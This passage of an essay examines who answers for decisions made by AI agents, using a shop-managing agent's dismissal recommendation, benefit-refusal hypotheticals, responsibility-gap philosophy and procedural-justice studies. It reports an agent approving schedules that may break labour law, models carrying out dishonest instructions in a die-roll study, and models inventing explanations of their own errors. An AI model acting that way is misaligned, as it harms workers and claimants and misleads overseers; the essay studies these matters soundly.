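The staff member who prompted Luna had a large influence. Without the prompt there would have been no recommendation, at least not then, and Luna changed its recommendation from a warning to dismissal just after being reminded of earlier warnings. Andon Labs admits that "we had to remind her to act", and Barmann thought the humans had led the agent to its decision. If the staff member had the authority to dismiss and had already decided that the worker should go, the staff member was the author of the decision and Luna's recommendation was a formality. Someone without that authority would be more like a colleague who reports a problem to the boss. The same person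 may also have written the prompts and reviewed the result.

That leaves the reviewers, who had authority and access to the full history but may not have exercised judgment. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports, citing Time, that the company's human managers intervene only if Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision. If the reviewers asked only whether the dismissal was lawful and ethical, no human considered whether it was warranted. They could have approved it even if they thought the two-week improvement plan was better.

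Two pieces of evidence suggest that they went further. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier", which is an opinion on the merits, although he gave it after the event. Andon Labs also overruled Luna soon afterwards on a question unrelated to law or ethics. Luna wanted to replace the dismissed worker with a candidate who had missed the first scheduled interview, but the company insisted on at least one confirmed reference. Luna could not reach any of the referees, and the candidate did not get the job.

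On this evidence, people at Andon Labs probably authored the dismissal, with Luna as their adviser. This conclusion depends on at least one reviewer having weighed the case, since a company can know or judge things only through the people who work for it. That reviewer would have had a real question to consider, because if Luna did let eleven late arrivals pass without comment, the worker had some reason to think the shop did not care much about punctuality. A co-worker told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, partly because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity".

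The shop's schedules come closer to having no author. TechFeed reports that Luna once approved seven straight days of shifts, which may have broken California labour law. If nobody at Andon Labs looked at that schedule first, nobody there knew or judged the reasons for it, even though the company would bear the legal risk as the employer.

### Hiding behind the machine, and taking the blame for it

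Some philosophers and social scientists start by asking who gets blamed for a bad decision. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham introduced the term "agency laundering" in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). A person launders agency by handing an action to a technology or process and letting it prevent others from demanding an account of the result. Their examples include Uber's management of its drivers and the algorithmic evaluation of schoolteachers. A school district that dismisses a teacher over a low score can present the score as neutral and reliable, leaving the teacher to dispute the formula. But the district chose the formula and decided what would happen to teachers with low scores.

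The US government's attempt to blame ChatGPT for its sorting of the humanities grants fits this description well. Andon Labs is a less obvious case. The company published its own prompts and admitted that Luna had needed a reminder, so anyone who reads the full story can see that humans were involved. But it also announced that an AI boss had fired someone, which draws attention away from the people who approved the dismissal. It also had a commercial reason to tell the story that way, if Barmann is right that the shop is mainly a marketing tool for the startup.

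Agency laundering protects people who had control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can absorb the blame despite having had very little control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, faced with confusing readings, stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors. Elish pointed to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions and then handed control back to them when flying by hand was hardest.

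A caseworker who approves an agent's benefit refusals could end up in the same position. The caseworker has the authority and signs the letters, but with hundreds of files a day cannot check the medical evidence behind each one. When a refusal turns out to be disastrous, the benefits office can point out that a human approved it. Agency laundering and a moral crumple zone can occur together if managers first describe the agent as objective and then, when that defense fails, blame the caseworker for not catching its mistake.

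Neither account is enough to identify the author. A critic who accuses an agency of laundering has to show that somebody there had control, and a critic who defends the caseworker has to show that the caseworker did not. The four conditions are meant to help with both. But an institution could abuse them by making caseworkers tick a box to confirm that they have read and considered each file, which would make the caseworkers easier to blame without giving them more time to read.

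### Whether the rule-writer is author enough

Institutions can argue that a human wrote the rule and the agent only applied it, so the rule-writer is the author of every result. This is convincing for some rules. If a legislature denies a benefit to anyone with an income above a fixed limit, the legislators have already judged every such case, and an official who reconsidered each one would mostly add inconsistency. Even then, the rule-writer answers only for the rule. If an agent misreads a payslip and refuses someone whose income is below the limit, the refusal contradicts what the legislators decided.

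The reply fails at Andon Market because Luna, the AI agent, wrote the attendance policy. If writing the rule makes someone the author, Luna was the author of the dismissal. Under the policy, repeated lateness also only *could* lead to dismissal, so somebody still had to decide whether it should. Looking to the humans at Andon Labs does not help much, because they had told Luna to open a shop and make a profit, and that instruction does not cover what to do with a worker who is often late.

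Instructions to agents are often about this vague, and there is experimental evidence that vagueness affects how people behave. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the basic task, participants saw die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others had a program report for them. Of those who used a program, one group wrote explicit rules for what to report after each roll, another chose the data it would learn from, and another only set a goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

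About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who gave the program explicit rules and 12% to 16% of those who only set a goal. Participants who chose a profit goal never had to tell the program to lie.

In other studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a large language model. They did not consistently ask the model for more cheating than the person, but the models carried out fully dishonest instructions in roughly 60% to 95% of cases, compared with roughly 25% to 40% for human agents, depending on the model and the task. Adding a specific ban on cheating to the prompt reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

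Rolling dice for small sums is very different from dismissing someone, and the models are now old. A die roll also has a correct answer, whereas reasonable managers can disagree about whether to dismiss a worker for lateness. The more useful finding for authorship is the gap between giving explicit rules and setting a goal. The vague instruction hid the authorship of the participants who chose profit. They could have chosen accuracy, and it is hard to believe that most of them did not know what they were asking for.

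A vague instruction can also leave a decision with no author. Suppose two employers each tell an agent to "bring staff costs down", and in both cases the agent dismisses the three workers with the most sick leave. The first employer knew from the agent's earlier work that it would do this, and so decided to dismiss those workers without saying so. The second expected the agent to renegotiate the cleaning contract. That employer was careless, perhaps badly so, but did not judge anyone's case. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to find out what each employer expected and whether they looked at the agent's plan before it took effect.

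Even a careful rule-writer cannot foresee every case. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Its writers had cars and buses in mind. The rule does not settle whether a child may bring in an electric toy car, because its writers never weighed the child's fun against other visitors' peace, so someone has to make that choice when the child arrives. Luna's policy has a similar gap in the word "unexcused". If the city cancels a worker's early bus, the worker may be late every morning with a good explanation but no formal excuse. An agent that counts those mornings towards dismissal has made a choice the policy's writer never considered. The writer could become the author of the result only by hearing about the bus and deciding what to do.

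The writer may also have left by then. Something like this happened to Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer in the United States who described his dismissal in 2018. According to The Conversation, a previous manager had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system, and several automated systems then began removing him. His current managers could not explain what was happening or overrule it. The dismissal had no author, since the former manager may never have intended it and the current managers wanted him to stay.

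The Conversation attributes the failure to a lack of AI, since the systems involved had no knowledge of personnel work and could not learn. A modern agent might well have detected that Diallo was still doing his job and that his managers were protesting. That would have helped only if the agent could pause the process and one of those managers had the power to reverse it.

Someone can still be responsible for a rule after the people who wrote it have left. Statutes outlive the legislators who passed them, but current officials and judges interpret them, and the current legislature can repeal them. An institution can provide similar oversight of an agent's instructions by giving a named person the authority to change them and the time to review what the agent does with them. Otherwise the agent may go on applying a departed manager's instructions to workers the manager never met.

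## What answerability requires and whether agents leave a gap in it

Somebody may owe an explanation for a decision that has no author. Ibrahim Diallo's managers never chose to dismiss him and could not stop the systems that carried out the dismissal, but they were still the people he could reasonably ask for an explanation. Answerability is the standing duty and ability to give one's reasons for a decision to the people it affects and to respond to their objections. The duty can exist without the ability, as it did for Diallo's managers. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether AI causes harms for which nobody is responsible, and the answer depends largely on which kind of responsibility they mean.

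### Answering, blaming and paying

Gary Watson's *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996) separates attributability from accountability. An action is attributable to people when it shows what they value. They are accountable for it when others may make demands of them and blame or punish them for falling short. If a manager approves dismissals without reading the files, a friend may conclude that the manager is callous but is usually not entitled to impose a penalty.

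T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that people are responsible for whatever depends on their judgment, because it makes sense to ask them to justify it. Angela Smith argued in 2012 that all moral responsibility is answerability in this sense, whereas David Shoemaker had argued in 2011 that answerability is only one kind of responsibility, alongside Watson's two. For example, a father may still love a cruel son while seeing no good reason to. His love reveals a lot about him, but it isn't based on a judgment he could be asked to defend. On Smith's view, a manager is responsible for a dismissal only to the extent that it reflects the manager's judgment. Shoemaker's view leaves more room to resent a manager who had no regard for the worker.

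Explainability is how far people can work out what produced a system's output. Answering for an action requires more. As Kiener explains in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), it means giving the reasons that seemed to justify the action, whereas a purely causal account is closer to an eyewitness report. An engineer might trace a benefit refusal to six words in a medical report without knowing whether those words justified the refusal.

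Liability, the legal duty to bear the cost of a wrong, can exist even when nobody can explain the decision that caused it. Suppose an agent fires a warehouse worker in Leeds after six years. The log is gone, the vendor has replaced the model, and the manager named on the dismissal letter never saw the case. In a British unfair-dismissal claim, the employer has to show its reason for the dismissal and normally loses if it can't. The worker would therefore win compensation because nobody can say why the job ended, but still wouldn't know whether the agent confused them with somebody else, or what to say at the next interview.

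The law can also fail to hold the responsible people liable. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* describes cases in which no one is liable because the technology took over the decision. It also describes cases in which the law can create a moral crumple zone by holding the nearest human operator liable.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Andreas Matthias introduced the "responsibility gap" in 2004. His subject was "learning automata", machines whose behaviour changes with experience. The argument starts from an ordinary thought about blame, which *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* illustrates with a driver whose wheel comes off. If she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure, she is not to blame for the damage. The argument then runs as follows:

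1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody had that control or foresight over the particular thing the learning machine did.
3. The machine cannot be responsible, because it is not a moral agent.
4. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias presented this as a dilemma. Society can use such machines and accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do, or it can give them up and keep responsibility. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers had warned that the weapon might choose the wrong targets, the commanding officer had not ordered the attack, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that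 armies should not use such weapons.

The overnight benefits agent could produce a less dramatic case. Suppose the benefits office tests it on thousands of old claims and finds that it makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers. Then the agent reads that a claimant "no longer attends the pain clinic", takes this as a sign of recovery and stops her payments, when in fact the clinic has closed. The developer has never heard of the clinic, the office tested the agent carefully, and no caseworker saw the file.

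The model behind this agent may stay the same from one claim to the next rather than learning as it goes. But Vallor and Vierkant (2024) note in *Find the Gap* that opacity, randomness in a model's outputs and complex interactions with other systems can also make individual actions unpredictable.

### Responsibility without control

The claim that responsibility requires control and foresight is persuasive for blame but much less so for answerability. Kiener uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they fully met that obligation. Shoemaker disagrees that the driver is answerable,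 because the accident did not reflect any judgment of the driver's.

On Kiener's test, the benefits office, the vendor and perhaps the developer are all answerable to the claimant, though each can refer her to another. Kiener calls having so many answerable people an abundance of responsibility and thinks the real difficulty is how to deal with them.

Kiener also allows the answer to be short. The driver might say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. After a death, he may have little else to offer. The claimant could still get her money back, but for that she needs someone to find out that the agent misread a sentence about a clinic. Kiener gives good reasons to think that people still have a duty to answer after they lose control, but they may have nothing useful to tell her.

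Vallor and Vierkant object that humans often lack control and self-knowledge too. They cite research, some of which they acknowledge is contested, suggesting that fatigue, hunger and unnoticed biases affect people's choices and that people often invent reasons for them afterwards. In their example, a clinician misses a diagnosis and cannot say why, even in hindsight, but both the clinician and the patient know who has to answer for it. If not knowing one's real reasons removed responsibility, human managers would often escape it too.

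### An unpredictable act that somebody planned for

The benefits office could have predicted that its agent would misread something, though not that it would misread the note about the clinic. Johannes Himmelreich and Deborah Johnson have both argued that people who deploy a system they can expect to behave unpredictably are responsible for the harm it does. Similarly, a restaurant that knows one oyster in a thousand will make somebody ill can't excuse itself by saying it didn't expect a customer to fall ill.

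Defenders of the gap reply that if such systems make fewer mistakes than people, refusing to use them would do more harm. That is a serious reply for self-driving cars, where there is no time to consult a person, but it is weaker for benefits. The benefits office could let the agent approve claims and send every proposed refusal to a caseworker, though this would cause some delay.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* uses the philosopher Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for an act that culpably leaves the person who does it knowing less than they should. A hospital that adopts an opaque system loses insight into its diagnoses, but one that refuses the system remains exposed to human bias and error, so either choice leaves it culpably ignorant of something. The benefits office faces a similar trade-off when it chooses the agent. If it also keeps no log of what the agent read,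 it becomes more ignorant for very little gain.

The word "autonomous" can hide these choices, as Medsker and Virmani argue in a 2026 article on AIhub. Computer scientists call a system autonomous if it can operate without a prompt at each step. For Kant and many moral philosophers after him, an autonomous being can govern itself by principles it recognises as binding. The agent that stopped the claimant's payments was autonomous only in the engineering sense. People set its goal, gave it access to the payment system and decided that refusals could take effect overnight. However, Medsker and Virmani accept that no single actor fully controls what such a system does. Better vocabulary makes it easier to see who made the earlier choices, but it does not explain why the agent treated the note as evidence of recovery.

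### Several gaps, no gap, or a welcome one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, in which wrongdoers have a legitimate excuse. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own actions to one another, such as a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain themselves to citizens, for example because discretion has passed to data analysts at private companies. An active responsibility gap arises if the people who build or use AI do not notice, or do not care, that they ought to prevent harm.

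The claimant's problem is mainly a gap in public accountability, so finding someone to punish would not solve it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that complex bureaucracies can produce gaps without machine learning, which fits Diallo's case.

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that people can hold a human responsible if they can trace the harm to one. Where they can't, and the machine is not a fit subject for blame, the demand for a responsible party was mistaken from the start. Tigard adds that people already cope with unpredictable creatures, such as dogs that bite, by demanding better behaviour in future. These arguments count against the idea that every misfortune needs a culprit. But a public agency took on its duty to the claimant before the mistake happened, and it still has that duty even if nobody there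 can say what the agent did.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices sacrifice one serious obligation to another, as when doctors have one ventilator and two patients. Whoever chooses may suffer guilt and unfair blame. Danaher assumes a machine suffers neither, so handing it the choice could spare people a burden nobody should carry. Danaher limits this argument to tragic choices and reliable systems. Danaher also wants open deliberation before anyone delegates such choices, partly to stop institutions from using tragedy as an excuse to avoid responsibility.

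Few firings for lateness are tragic in this sense. Redundancies sometimes are, for example when a company has to lay off one of two equally good workers. Even then, the worker who is laid off can fairly ask why the company had to lay anyone off. Danaher also suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be preferable because it conceals how it weighed the competing considerations, but that concealment is hard to reconcile with answerability. When the claims really are equal, drawing lots would spare the manager the choice just as well, and the company could fully explain how it chose.

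### Somebody who can be moved

Vallor and Vierkant attribute the gap to a lack of vulnerability. When a clinician gets a diagnosis wrong, the patient's anger or hurt can shame the clinician into taking more care. They see responsibility largely as a practice through which people make one another better at considering others. Software feels no shame, and the people around it are often too far from those affected to feel shame for what it does.

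They test this by changing the clinician example. An AI system makes the diagnosis, and a medical professional only checks samples of its results. After a disastrous error, it is unclear why that professional, and not a data scientist on the same team, should answer to the patient. But if a single medic had invented, built and deployed the system, that medic would clearly have to answer. The medic understands the error no better than the professional in the first case, but has a different relationship to the patient.

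In another of their examples, an airline desk agent faces a stranded passenger but cannot rebook the flight or call anyone who can. The passenger's anger can hurt this employee without improving anything. So somebody who answers for a decision needs influence over it as well as vulnerability. But it is doubtful that vulnerability is always necessary. A claimant would probably rather deal with a cool, distant official who can restore her payments than a remorseful one who can't.

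Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), goes further and argues that something is missing even when the AI makes the right decision. Susienka argues that people who lose coverage for a life-saving treatment deserve to have the decision made, and explained to them, by someone who appreciates what is at stake for them. Susienka defends a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, with the public deciding which. Decisions about benefits that keep someone housed are plausible candidates. It is unclear how much this right would be worth if the person deciding had three hundred other files that day.

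### A theorem about unallocated responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to establish a responsibility gap mathematically. They consider groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and ask whether it is possible to divide responsibility for an outcome among the members under four rules:

- Only members who helped cause the outcome receive a share.
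- Nobody's share exceeds the probability that they could have assigned to the outcome when they acted.
- At least one share is more than trivial.
- The shares add up to 1.

Each AI agent gets an autonomy score, calculated by multiplying the fraction of its behaviour that falls outside human approval by a fraction measuring how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. The theorem applies to loops in which an AI agent and a person adapt to each other's responses.

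Suppose the smallest loop has *n* members, and the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents in such loops is Λ. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that for some outcomes of the loop, no member's foresight can exceed 1 − Λ. Their shares of responsibility then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), which falls below 1 once Λ exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, the "horizon" of the title. With three members and a score of 0.7, the shares total at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. More audits would help only if they also made the agents less autonomous.

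Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the result on 3,000 randomly generated groups. They acknowledge that this tests whether the model is internally consistent, not whether it describes real organisations.

The theorem does not cover the claimant's case because her payments stopped without any exchange between the agent and a human. Tibebu and Shemtaga regard such one-way processes as governable at any level of autonomy. That result is uncomfortable, since an agent could refuse claims all night with nobody watching and still count as governable. Andon Market had a loop, because Luna and the staff responded to each other. The threshold for a loop of two is 0.5, but Luna probably scored well below it for the dismissal because people had to approve that decision.

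The rule about foresight is the weakest part. Suppose an employer installs an agent knowing that it will wrongly dismiss one worker in twenty. When it does, the rule limits the employer's share of responsibility to 5%, even though the employer accepted the risk. The proof sketch also doesn't adequately justify the step from limited information to limited foresight. If an agent refuses 95% of claims, an official can predict the next refusal with 95% confidence without knowing how the agent reasons.

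Answerability also doesn't have to be split into shares that add up to 1, since three officials can each owe the claimant a full explanation. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility they describe disappears if responsibility can belong to the group as a whole.

### Whether an institution can answer

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, with views that do not simply copy those of its members. Suppose a panel of three considers a case under a policy that requires dismissal if a worker was persistently late and had no good excuse.

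| Panel member | Persistently late? | No good excuse? | Dismiss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each question and then applies the policy, it dismisses a worker whom two of its three members, Ben and Chloe, would have kept. Neither can defend the dismissal as their own view. The panel can still answer for it, because it found persistent lateness and no excuse, and the worker can dispute either finding. List and Pettit hold a group responsible when it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

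*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the AI responsibility gap is one of two older problems. Either many individuals each contributed too little to be responsible, or a collective is responsible as a collective. The claimant's case could be described either way, but the office can answer as a collective only if it has reasons to give. The panel's reasons are in its votes, but nobody at the benefits office found that the claimant had recovered. The staff cannot defend the agent's finding until one of them has read the medical report. The office would also need to give that person the authority to speak for it and restore the payments. Without that authority, the person would be in the same position as the airline desk agent.

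### Whether an AI agent can answer

Suppose the claimant explains in the office's chat window that the clinic closed. The agent apologises, writes that it had taken the note as a sign of recovery, and restores her payments. Many philosophers would hesitate to call this an answer, even though it looks like one.

Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, draw on Robert Brandom's view that people who assert something commit themselves to defending it if challenged. They argue that if machines cannot be held responsible, this affects when anyone can treat their outputs as reasons for belief. Bryson (2026), in *Limits of Autonomy*, describes responsibility as something a society's moral agents assign to one another as peers. Bryson draws a comparison with parrots, which care about social status and take part in human households but will never take part in human law.

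List has suggested that some AI systems could bear a form of responsibility much as group agents such as companies do. But a company has staff who can feel ashamed and assets that a court can seize. An AI agent has only the assets someone gives it, and Vallor and Vierkant deny that today's systems can feel shame.

The agent would not need feelings for its text to count as the *office's* answer, but the reason it gives would have to be the one that actually produced the refusal. Vallor and Vierkant warn that language models often make up explanations of their own errors. The claimant's objection would also have to be able to change the result for the right reason, such as news that the clinic had closed, and not through flattery or a threat. The office would have to stand by what the agent wrote, so that it could not tell her in March that the problem was the clinic and in April that it was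 her savings. To do that, it would need to keep a record, since an agent may lose track of its own commitments, as Luna did with the employee handbook.

If all this held, the agent would be like a good spokesperson. To answer *for itself*, it would also have to express its own judgments, which it could defend or give up. If Vallor and Vierkant are right, it would also need something to lose. The claimant may not care about the difference once her payments are back, but Susienka would reply that the claimant was owed a person's involvement before the payments stopped.

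## What people need from a procedure before they accept a bad outcome

A claimant can get an honest answer from the benefits office and still lose her benefit. Whether she accepts the refusal, appeals, or tells her neighbours that the office cheated her will depend partly on how badly she needs the money and partly on how the office treated her during the process. Psychologists study this second influence as procedural justice, which is how fair people think a decision process is, apart from its outcome.

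Procedural justice in this sense is the claimant's opinion of the procedure, and she may hate an excellent one or like a worthless one. When human staff did the work, a pleasant procedure took time and effort, which limited how much of it an institution could fake. AI agents weaken that limit because one agent can be patient with ten thousand people at once.

### Five things people look for

Researchers divide procedural justice in different ways, but five parts recur. Voice is the chance to give one's side, as when the shop worker who keeps arriving late tells the manager that the city cancelled the early bus. Neutrality means the manager goes by the timesheets and applies the same policy to everyone. Respect means treating the worker politely and with dignity, for example by holding the conversation in private. The worker also needs to believe that the manager has trustworthy motives and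 isn't using the lateness as an excuse to save on wages. The fifth part is explanation, which means the manager gives the reasons for the decision in terms the worker can follow.

The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a different list in 1980. On his account, people judge a procedure by whether it is consistent, suppresses bias, uses accurate information, allows for correction, represents the concerns of those affected and meets ethical standards. An outsider could check most of these. An auditor could learn from the benefits office's files whether it corrects its mistakes, but not whether the claimant felt respected.

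### Why being heard matters

Modern research on the subject began with John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor. Their experiments, collected in *Procedural Justice* (1975), compared procedures in which each side presents its own evidence with procedures in which the decision-maker controls the investigation. Participants tended to find the first kind fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker reasoned that people who take a dispute to a judge give up control over the decision, so they want to control the evidence, which is their remaining way to influence it.

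Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered another explanation in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). They argued that people care about their standing in the groups they belong to and infer it from how those in authority treat them. A manager who listens to the worker's story about the bus shows that the worker's view counts. If this is right, being heard has value even when it cannot change the result.

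Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested the two explanations in 1990 with 179 students, who received a goal for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to affect the goal still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. A sense of control explained only part of the benefit of voice.

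In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked the same question about automated decisions. If applicants want an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should want it more when the system makes more mistakes. In the experiment, 1,919 American job seekers saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would rather face. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which safeguards they offered.

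| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that a job seeker chose it |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 percentage points |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
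| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

The value of the appeal changed by no more than five percentage points as the error rate rose, a difference Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as negligible. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, because 92% of the job seekers correctly recalled that the error rate had varied.

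The result is evidence against the idea that people want an appeal only to fix errors, but it doesn't show that they want it for the respect it conveys. The job seekers knew that a human would review the decision, but they didn't know how often appeals succeed. Someone who expects reviewers to uphold almost every decision has little reason to value an appeal more when mistakes become more common.

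### What dismissed workers and underpaid workers did

The most relevant study for dismissals is *The Winding Road from Employee to Complainant* (2000), for which Lind, Jerald Greenberg, Kimberly Scott and Thomas Welchans interviewed 996 people who had recently been fired or laid off to learn who claimed wrongful termination. Claiming was most strongly correlated with how workers felt their employer had treated them at termination and with how much they expected to win. In a 2006 *Harvard Business Review* article, the management scholar Joel Brockner reported that 1% of the workers who thought the process had been very fair filed a claim, compared with 17% of those who thought it had been unfair.

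Good manners probably do not explain all of that gap. A worker preparing a lawsuit has reason to remember the final meeting as cold, and an employer who dismisses someone for a bad reason may also handle the dismissal badly. The study also did not establish which dismissals were wrongful.

A smaller field study, *Reactions to unjust dismissal and third-party dispute resolution*, used case files and interviews to examine why dismissed workers filed complaints and what they thought of a voluntary conciliation program. Concerns about procedure dominated both their reasons for filing and their views of the program. The study was exploratory, but its findings match those of the larger study on what angers people about losing a job.

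Neither study changed how an employer behaved. Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, had a chance to do so when a manufacturer lost two large contracts and temporarily cut wages by 15% at two plants. Pay stayed the same at a third plant, which served as a comparison.

At one plant, the company president spent about 90 minutes with the workers, including about an hour on questions. He showed them charts of the company's cash flow, said that the cut would avoid layoffs, and repeatedly expressed regret. At the other plant, a vice president announced the same cut in about 15 minutes, gave the lost contracts as the reason without apologising, and offered to answer one or two questions before catching a plane.

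Greenberg measured theft by the share of tools and supplies that the company could not account for. During the ten weeks of the pay cut, that share averaged 8.9% at the plant with the short meeting, 5.7% at the plant with the long one, and 3.7% where pay had not changed. Of the 52 workers still employed at the plant with the short meeting, 12 (23%) quit during the cut, while the rate at the other plants never exceeded 5%. Workers who had received the full explanation did not rate their pay as less fair than before, although they had taken the same cut as those at the plant with the short meeting.

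This evidence is unusually good because it records what people did with real money at stake. But the explanation was tested at only one plant, and the two plants may have differed in ways nobody measured. The meetings also differed in several ways, so the study cannot show whether the charts, the apology, the hour of questions or the president's rank made the difference. Greenberg also could not link the missing tools to individual workers.

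### How people rate human and algorithmic deciders

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Reuben Binns and colleagues ran three experiments in which participants judged automated decisions on matters such as loans and insurance. Participants applied much the same ideas of justice that people apply to human decisions, and some objected that a system had judged a person by what other people had done. The style of explanation mattered mainly when participants could compare several styles. Someone who loses a benefit usually receives a single letter, so better wording may improve their sense of fairness less than its designers hope.

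David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon studied personnel decisions in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020), using four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a randomized experiment with 1,654 people in a large organisation. Participants judged decisions by algorithms as less fair than identical decisions by humans because they assumed an algorithm would ignore context and anything it could not easily count.

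That assumption was reasonable for a system that received only attendance figures, but it is less so for an agent built on a language model, which can read the worker's message about the cancelled bus and ask when the next one runs. The agent may still give the message no weight in its decision.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested whether people see any point in a hearing before a machine. In their first experiment, 1,710 Americans read about a man named John who wanted a refund for a camera, release on bail or a shorter prison sentence. John always lost. A human or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing, and the reasoning was either easy or impossible to follow. In the hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.

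A second experiment repeated the bail case with 5,086 people. On a seven-point scale, they rated the algorithm's procedure 0.58 points less fair than the human's. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points and understandable reasoning by 0.30, and these gains did not detectably differ between human and algorithmic judges. An algorithm that offered both scored about as well as a human who offered neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". A human judge who offered both would still score higher than the algorithm.

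They also estimated why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, the sense that the judge understood John's perspective for 12%, and John's opportunity to speak for only 2%. These estimates depend on a strong assumption that cannot be verified from the data. If they are roughly right, better performance could close much of the gap. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' findings, because people can prefer human judges for their supposed accuracy and still want an appeal from an accurate machine.

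The closest experiment to benefit denials comes from the research organisation RAND. Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, gave 5,000 Americans two stories. In one, an employer turned down a well-qualified applicant. In the other, a state agency denied unemployment benefits to an eligible person after wrongly flagging the claim as possible fraud. Each story had one version in which people made the decision and another in which an AI algorithm did.

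For the job application, 65% of readers called the AI process unfair, compared with 23% for the human one. For the benefit claim, the figures were 70% and 42%. The agency had clearly made a mistake in both versions of the benefit story, so readers were more willing to forgive a mistake by officials than one by an algorithm. They also thought the algorithm was less accurate and less transparent, but not consistently more or less biased.

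Despite these large gaps in perceived fairness, respondents were only slightly more likely to say they would take legal action against an algorithm's decision than against a human's. So an institution should not assume that people who dislike its AI will challenge its decisions.

Most AI systems in institutions work alongside people. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) compared different degrees of human involvement in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants rated decisions fairest when a machine made a prediction and humans remained heavily involved, and least fair when the decisions were fully automated.

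### Imagined losses and changing machines

People in these comparisons of human and algorithmic deciders gave their opinion of John's hearing or imagined a rejection, but none of them went to jail or lost a benefit. Readers of the RAND story were also told that the applicant was eligible, whereas a real claimant who is refused may not know whether the agency is wrong or she has misunderstood the rules. Ratings on a seven-point scale can't show whether hunger and rent arrears make people care more about the result and less about courtesy, or make a cold refusal feel much worse.

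The "algorithm" in the older studies was also fairly abstract. John's computer took down his speech but did not ask him what he meant. Experiments with language models have since tested more directly whether people feel heard, though mostly outside adverse decisions. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that people felt more heard after an AI-written reply than after a human-written one, but felt less heard once they learned that the reply came from AI. In 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 people in which they labelled AI-written replies as written by either a human or an AI. People found the replies more supportive when they believed a human had written them.

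If an institution wants dismissed workers to feel heard, these results give it an awkward incentive to have an AI write the messages without telling the workers.

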